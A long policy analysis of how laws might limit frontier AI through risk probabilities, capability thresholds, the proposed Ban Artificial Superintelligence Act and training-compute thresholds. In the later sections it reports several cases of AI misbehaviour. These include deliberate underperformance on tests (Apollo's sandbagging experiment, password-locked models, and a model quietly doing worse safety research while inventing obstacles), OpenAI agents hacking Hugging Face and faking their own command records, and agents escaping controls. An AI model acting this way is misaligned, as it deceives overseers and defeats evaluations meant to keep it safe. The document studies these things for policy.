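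The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to a rule. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign may continue developing, selling or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Systemic risks here are large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

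The chapter sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies must sort each main risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may add estimates of risk to these tiers. They must also allow a safety margin for mistakes in testing and for safeguards that fail. Their estimates may be entirely qualitative. The chapter's example of a numerical estimate, "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage", has placeholders instead of numbers. METR's template for companies following the Code likewise describes an unacceptable tier by what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

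CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. They must at least define their risk tiers in advance, which makes it harder to change them after a bad test. Because the rule covers development as well as release, a company that signs cannot keep training an unacceptable model in-house. But two companies could set very different limits and both follow the Code.

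In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", and the assessor must consider the "probability and magnitude" of both the benefits and the risk. This definition contains no number. The draft's separate definition of catastrophic risk uses the same death and damage figures as California's SB 53, but those figures set the size of the harm, not its permitted probability.

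The draft's test could be more lenient than ordinary negligence law. Tarn's flawed filters create an expected loss of $650 million (0.5% of $130 billion). If the model would bring $1 billion in benefits, its safeguards pass the draft's test because the benefits exceed the expected loss. Judge Hand's formula considers only whether the better filters are worth their cost, and on the memo's figures they are. The draft's test also sets no upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Under Bostrom's basic model, a 90% chance of killing everyone would pass if the only alternative was never to build superintelligence.

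Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in itself. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Any sane passenger would refuse, but might accept the same risk if the taxi were rushing a dying child to hospital. However, the draft doesn't set a level of risk that is unacceptable whatever the benefit, like Britain's upper limit for nuclear plants.

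According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed private auditors would judge whether large developers' safeguards were acceptable. Developers would set their own risk thresholds. Those that broke the rules on safety frameworks and reporting could face court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day. The summary describes no automatic ban on releasing a model whose safeguards an auditor finds inadequate.

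### How risk models produce an estimate

To estimate the risk from an AI model, analysts start with a scenario, such as criminals using it to shut down a power grid. They split the attack into steps and estimate how many groups will try each year, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. They first make these estimates for attackers without the AI, using past incidents where they can. Then experts look at the AI's test results and estimate a range for how much it would help at each step. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of results.

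Suppose an attack has four steps, and criminals without AI have a 10% chance of completing each one. They would succeed in 1 in 10,000 attempts. If an AI raises their chance to 50% at each step, they would succeed in 1 in 16.

That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The experts may have said 50% for each step because they do not know how good the AI is. Perhaps it is equally likely to be an excellent assistant, giving a 90% chance at every step, or a useless one, leaving the chance at 10%. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all four is about 33%, five times as high as under independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence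 and that this is rarely justified.

Jackson and colleagues describe several other weaknesses. Tests can show that an AI has an ability, but not how often criminals will use that ability or how much harm they will do. Most risk models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. Because experts are scarce, some teams ask AI models to stand in for them, and so rely on the technology they are assessing.

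The most serious problem is that nobody can check the final estimate against past catastrophes, as insurers can check theirs against past floods. For loss of control, even the size of the harm is hard to estimate. Caputo and colleagues think numerical limits are more realistic for cyberattacks, because there are good records and smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones.

Risk models also leave out scenarios that nobody has thought of or had time to study, so Jackson and colleagues say that many estimates may in effect be lower bounds. Such estimates are therefore better for showing that a project exceeds a legal limit than for showing that it complies. If the limit is 1 in 20 million and a few scenarios add up to 1 in 1,000, a regulator has good evidence that the developer is over the limit, assuming the inputs are sound. But if those scenarios add up to only 1 in 50 million,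 the developer has not shown that it is under the limit, because the missing scenarios could raise the total above it.

A developer that could have to give up a training run because its risk estimate was too high would have a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate the probability of each step toward catastrophe, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators may still need to make their own estimates. Trials could check parts of a risk model, for instance by measuring how much better novices perform a hacking task with an AI's help.

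### Using the number to set capability limits

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues mainly propose using a risk threshold to help choose capability thresholds, the stated abilities that trigger a duty or a ban, rather than as the sole basis for deciding whether a company may go ahead. A regulator, or for now a company, would set the maximum risk, then use risk models to work out which abilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring it back down.

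Suppose the limit for a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that analysts estimate the risk at 1 in 500,000 for a model that can explain textbook methods, and 1 in 20,000 for one that can guide a novice through each laboratory step. The regulator would require strong safeguards for models that can guide a novice. Engineers would have to test for that ability, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack.

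Using a maximum acceptable probability to choose which abilities to watch for, rather than choosing them by instinct, also helps companies treat different dangers consistently. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely that was, so they might have been far stricter about one danger than another without realising it. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, separately from the abilities they watch for.

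Capability limits still require officials to guess the probability of catastrophe, but they do so when deciding which abilities to restrict, rather than when judging a particular model. This is a real improvement for criminal law, because officials can debate the estimate in public while no engineer's freedom is at stake. But if the original estimate was ten times too low, every developer that obeyed the limit would be taking ten times the intended risk, so regulators would need to revise the limits as evidence came in.

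### Uncertainty as a reason to stop

Supporters of a ban can cite the weakness of the estimates in its favour, arguing that a developer should not go ahead unless it can show that the chance of catastrophe is below the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" It calls for extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. The EU's Code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

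Nuclear regulators have a way to count uncertainty as risk. The NRC (1999) describes its safety goals as applying to the mean of the range of possible probabilities. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a training run has a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the system and the true figure is 1 in 100. The most likely figure is below the limit of 1 in 20 million, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000, far above it. Under a rule based on the mean, the developer could not defend the run by arguing that the danger was unproven.

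By the same arithmetic, the experts would need to put the chance of the 1 in 100 case at no more than about 1 in 250,000 to get the mean down to 1 in 20 million. Nobody can honestly be that confident about a new kind of AI. A legislature could choose a looser limit, but any limit close to those for aircraft or nuclear plants would probably stop all frontier development for now.

Critics can fairly object that this would also stop many harmless experiments. When people feared the Large Hadron Collider, physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable evidence about systems more capable than any that exist. AI agents also have a record of escaping their controls, which makes the worry more than a bare possibility.

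Uncertainty is a stronger reason for a pause if researchers can use the time to reduce it. Better trials and incident records might narrow estimates of the risk from cyberattacks within a few years. Estimates of the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system might be no narrower after decades of study. A numerical limit would then act as a permanent ban, because no developer could meet it. Legislators who want a permanent ban should vote for one openly rather than impose it through a numerical limit.

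## Limits on what an AI system may be able to do

Nobody can reliably measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, but testers can often find out whether it can break into a computer. Many proposals therefore use capability thresholds, which limit specific abilities instead of the probability of catastrophe. Some developers have included such thresholds in their safety policies since 2023. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, would put similar limits into American criminal law.

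### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as it stands in the version of the company's policy that took effect in July 2026. Setting a threshold like this takes four decisions:

1. Name a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy names "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".
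2. Choose an evaluation, a structured test of the ability. Anthropic looks at how quickly the overall capabilities of its models are improving.
3. Set a passing score. Anthropic's is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.
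4. Attach a consequence. The developer might have to publish a risk assessment, strengthen its security or stop work. A legislature could make the model illegal.

Faster research could cause harm indirectly, because better AI could do more of the research and produce still better AI. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), progress could then outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

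The obvious way to test a model's research ability is to give it research tasks and grade its work, but a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. The forum user wunan quotes a reader of one of Anthropic's system cards (the documents that developers publish about new models) who noticed that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reporting that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

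A developer can instead ask its staff how much AI helps them. In the same system card, the heaviest users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found the results provided "little evidence" about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. People may still misjudge their own speed, even though the tools have improved a great deal since then.

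The legal consequence of crossing a capability threshold has to suit the threshold's purpose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, so a law that attached a prison sentence to crossing this threshold might have criminalised models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk.

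Under a company policy, the developer makes all four decisions and can change any of them. A statute could at least take away the developer's control over the passing score and the consequence of failing.

### Whether Anthropic has doubled its speed

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about 15 staff interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

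The main measurement uses an index that combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
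| The index under other choices of analysis | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If a law banned further development once progress reached twice its earlier speed, the outcome for Anthropic would depend on who had the burden of proof. The true speedup could easily be 1.6 times, and just as easily 2.4, so a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Anthropic had passed the limit, and Anthropic could not prove that it was still below it.

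The law would also have to address what causes the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled and the causes add up, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and a strict limit set at a doubling "due to AI" would not apply yet. Anthropic's threshold is looser, since the speed-up only has to be plausibly attributable to AI.

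Knowledgeable people have read the evidence differently. In early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in this investigation and did not see the unredacted findings.

Other outsiders are in the same position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator that could demand the documents would know more than the public but might still be unsure.

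Mowshowitz also points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If a specialist can be wrong by that much, AI systems might cross a legal threshold only weeks before they become dangerous, even if legislators expected it to give a year's warning.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system has to meet only one of the definitions. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

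The first definition seems to have narrowed before the sponsors introduced the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September also covered systems that only match people, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the wording that Stan reports, a system that equals a competent professional at most desk work but surpasses nobody would not be superintelligence.

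It could still be illegal, because the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
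- the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive people
- the ability to modify its own functions

The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits. Deployment includes use inside the company, so the ban would cover internal prototypes like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

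The words "possess" and "fund" extend the ban beyond developers. An investor could break it by paying for a training run, and a university could break it by keeping a downloaded copy of a model. A company that trained a model in good faith and then discovered a listed trait would possess an illegal system, which could discourage it from testing thoroughly. According to the sponsors' September summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. People who promptly report such a capability, and hold the model only while they study or remove that capability, would need clear legal protection.

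The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems. Stan reports that these are systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

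This pause has no end date, and meeting the conditions for ending it depends on politicians who may oppose the scheme. If a president left posts in the department empty, or Congress refused to pay for them, the pause would continue, and AI companies would have an unusual reason to lobby for a new regulator.

The Associated Press notes in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years would apply only in some cases. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced closure. Under the sponsors' summary, these penalties cover both successful violations and attempts to get around the rules. The criminal clause covers both intentional and reckless violations. The more severe such penalties are, the more precisely the law needs to describe the banned systems.

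Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Some AI safety campaigners are less keen. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call in a statement that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Whether today's models would be illegal

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. The sponsors' own press release is part of the evidence, since it describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, and the bill lists both abilities.

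METR's estimate gives some support to the claim about research. Most people would probably agree that doubling the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but they might not if the true speedup is 1.3 times. Schlangen adds that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

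If automating any part of the work were enough, though, the bill would ban a program that schedules experiments overnight. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, which a defence lawyer would argue means all of it. AISI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the process is not fully automated. American courts are supposed to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so the lawyer might well win.

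METR also measured a company's progress, but the bill bans individual systems, so a prosecutor would have to show that one particular system could greatly accelerate research. Anthropic's speed depends on its staff, chips and software as well as on several models. Some of the most capable models are not available to customers, and Mowshowitz reports that including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

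The hacking trait is much easier to prove than the research trait. OpenAI's agents showed it when they broke into Hugging Face, and some of them also faked parts of their own command records, which might count as deceiving people. So Schlangen is right that some existing models have a listed trait.

The sponsors may not see this as a mistake. They said that current models have these abilities, and they may want the law to cover those models. If so, they are proposing something much bigger than a ban on superintelligence, and they should tell voters so. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a system far from superintelligence could still have one of the traits.

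Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses this term once and does not define it. AISI says the term often refers to full automation, with no human intervention. A ban defined that way would not affect today's models, but it might take effect only after people had lost control of the process. Legislators could set a lower threshold, such as AI doing 90% of the research. They would then have to decide whether to measure that share in hours, tasks or computing power, and companies would prefer whichever gave the lowest figure.

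### Naming abilities or naming outcomes

Campaigners often describe the AI they want to ban as AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that this description cannot work as a legal definition, because the law has to apply before the harm happens and nobody could prove that a system meets the definition until then. A ban therefore has to name the abilities that make extinction possible, precisely enough for someone to test for them. Hernández suggests self-replication, resource acquisition and systematic deception as examples.

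Hernández has worked as a corporate lawyer and expects companies to exploit any vagueness. Multinationals already legally avoid much of the tax that legislators meant them to pay. A country can survive tax avoidance, but it might not survive companies avoiding most of a ban on AGI. Hernández therefore also wants strict liability, and penalties too large for a company to treat as a business expense.

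The claim about outcomes is slightly overstated. A court can decide that someone created a danger before anyone gets hurt, as it does in cases of reckless endangerment. But the court would then have to estimate the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Hernández is right that a test of a specific ability would give the court firmer evidence.

Hernández's main model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. International inspectors use the first two to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from export controls, so they are less like bans than they seem. The figures are precise because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas no one knows which abilities, at what level, would let an AI escape human control.

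The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is closer to the approach that Hernández criticises. It covers systems that can seriously damage national security by making the human authorities ineffective. Testers could not safely let a system try this to find out whether it can. But Pinsent Masons reports that the bill would also require monitoring of precursors and curbs on them. Introducing the bill, Alex Sobel told parliament that a superintelligent AI would be able to improve and replicate itself and resist being shut down. Testers could check for those abilities in a sealed computer system if the seal held.

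The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves governments to define the red lines. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. The organisers gave examples, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, but did not settle on a list. This probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it also means that nobody can yet test a model against the red lines. The United States looks unlikely to join an agreement by the deadline. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports.

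| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic | Duties the company has set itself |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or one precursor trait | A new federal department and the courts | Prison or forced closure |
| UK bill | Ability to damage national security by making the authorities ineffective | The courts | Large fines or prison |
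| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Whatever governments agree | Governments | Whatever governments agree |

### Ways around a precise list

Critics of detailed definitions can point to the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, which named certain guns and listed military features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed enough of these features to comply and kept selling very similar rifles.

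An AI developer could evade a limit on capabilities in several ways. If the law banned any model that could carry out a whole research project, a company could divide the work between two models, neither of which could complete it alone. If the law banned models that scored 50% or more on an official test, the company could keep training until its model scored 49%. It might also train the model to do badly on that test while barely reducing the underlying ability.

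A vaguer law might be harder to evade, because a company that does not know the exact limit has a reason to stay well away from it. Tax authorities sometimes use general rules of this kind against arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid tax. But such rules work best when companies trust the officials who interpret them and expect to deal with them for years. A developer that thinks it is months away from AGI may not care what the regulator will think of it later.

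American drug law combines Congress's list of controlled drugs with a broader rule. Since 1986, the law has also covered chemicals that are substantially similar to some of the listed drugs, if they are meant for human consumption. A chemist therefore can't escape the law just by changing one atom in a listed drug. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made it similar to a controlled drug.

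The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also combines a list with a broader phrase, but its "could lead to" covers far more than the drug law's "substantially similar." For example, a good memory or skill at writing code could lead to superintelligence. The bill would be fairer if the broader clause covered only abilities as dangerous as those on the list, and if prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew about them. It would still be harder to apply than the drug law, because chemists can compare two molecules much more easily than testers can compare two abilities.

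### How tests miss an ability

If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have managed to bring it out.

Testers sometimes miss an ability because they ask in the wrong way. A model that fails after one plain request may succeed with better instructions, more time, suitable tools or more attempts. If a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, testers who try once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

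Small tests also give unreliable scores. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and a model must solve at least half to reach the threshold. A model that solves 60% of such tasks in the long run has about a 13% chance of falling short, while one that solves 40% has about a 24% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 200 tasks, both chances fall below 1%. But a task that would take an expert several days is expensive to write and check, so tests of the most advanced abilities tend to be small.

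A correct test result can also go out of date. After a model's release, people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further on examples of a particular skill. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Developers can allow for this by setting the passing score well below the dangerous level and repeating the tests every few months. But under a ban on possession, a legal model could become illegal because someone else wrote software that made it more capable.

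A model may also perform below its ability. In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. Apollo let the model find a document explaining that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. The model got 34% right, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The situation was artificial and the model is now old, but a score that stays just under a legal limit could have the same cause.

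Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability. In another experiment from 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models on a few examples of good work without the password often restored their full performance. To use this method, testers would need permission to retrain the developer's model. They would also need examples of good work, which might be impossible to write for an ability that no human has.

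On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

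Evaluators could guard against this by describing each task in several ways and counting the highest score. That would not help with a model that recognised every version as a test and held back equally on all of them.

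## Limits on the computing power used in training

A model may deliberately do badly on a test, but that doesn't change how much computing power was used to train it. Several laws and bills therefore use compute thresholds, which are limits or triggers set by the number of operations in a training run. Engineers can estimate that number before the run starts, but it has become a poorer guide to what the finished model can do.

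### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Legal thresholds apply to the total number of FLOPs used in all of a model's training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can do per second. Writers often confuse the two.

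A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each a word or part of a word. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter.

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Training on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold, though Tarn's customers would probably not notice the difference between the two models.

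An investigator who does not know the size of the model can instead estimate the computation used in training from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. That data centre could do the same work in about two days.

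### What the thresholds trigger

Most American bills take their threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump has since revoked the order. The European Union chose lower thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS.

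| Law or bill | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Evaluation, risk management, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million a year | A published safety framework as well |
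| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Above 10^26 | Federal testing, and no release without it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26, and over three years more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework and yearly audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 | A pause until a new regulator is ready |

New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions as California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

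SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If Tarn trained the smaller of its two models and then spent another 5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 and the law would apply. Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill refers only to the computing power used to train the system, so a developer could dispute whether later additions count.

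Some legislators have set thresholds based on the cost of training, either alongside a threshold on the number of operations or in place of one. The vetoed SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That condition would have weakened the law every year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If cloud prices fell at the same rate, a training run that cost $100 million one year would cost $67 million the next and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable.

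A revenue test exempts small companies, but it measures a company's sales rather than what it is building. Under SB 53, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a spending test, but its heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so the same laboratory would be exempt from them.

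### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer has to book chips and choose the size of the model and its training data before training starts. SB 53 can therefore cover a developer that has "initiated the training" and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. This would be a great advantage in a criminal ban, because engineers would know whether a run was legal before they started it.

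Few companies train models large enough to reach the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database had three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a compute threshold exempts everyone below it, and that the few companies above it do training runs that large only once or twice a year.

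Compute is also related to capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Within a family of models trained in the same way, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times as much compute raised a model's score by about 0.39 points. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so the tenfold increase matched about eight months of progress.

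*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators have no independent technical way to check the computing power figures that developers report, or to detect training runs that they have not disclosed.

### Why the same number means less each year

Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09, Grok 4 a score of 2.51 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, which puts GPT-5 about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training and used a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 is not among the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 floating-point operations. A ban on training above that threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but probably not GPT-5, which scored higher than both.

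Better algorithms and better training data are the main reason. Researchers measure their effect by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. It seems to fall by a factor of several each year, but estimates vary enormously. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a factor of ten a year and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects lower estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

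The last column below shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the performance of a 10^26 model to need only 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | About 10 times (80% interval: 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | About 60 times | 7 months |

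In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect slower change. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing improvements from small models and retraining them, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Using other published research, they estimated that improvements they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than a hundredfold at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in these experiments grew from sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

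If that pattern holds, a developer below the legal threshold gains less from new methods than the headline rates of progress suggest. But the experiments used only up to about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, and they did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger original with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, someone could copy most of the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 3 × 10^24, though a result from such an old, small model may not apply to newer, larger ones. SB 53 adds up the compute that a developer uses to modify an existing model, but a new model trained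 on another model's outputs is arguably not a modification.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The final version dropped the provision. CSIS suggests that legislators realised other techniques could produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would miss.

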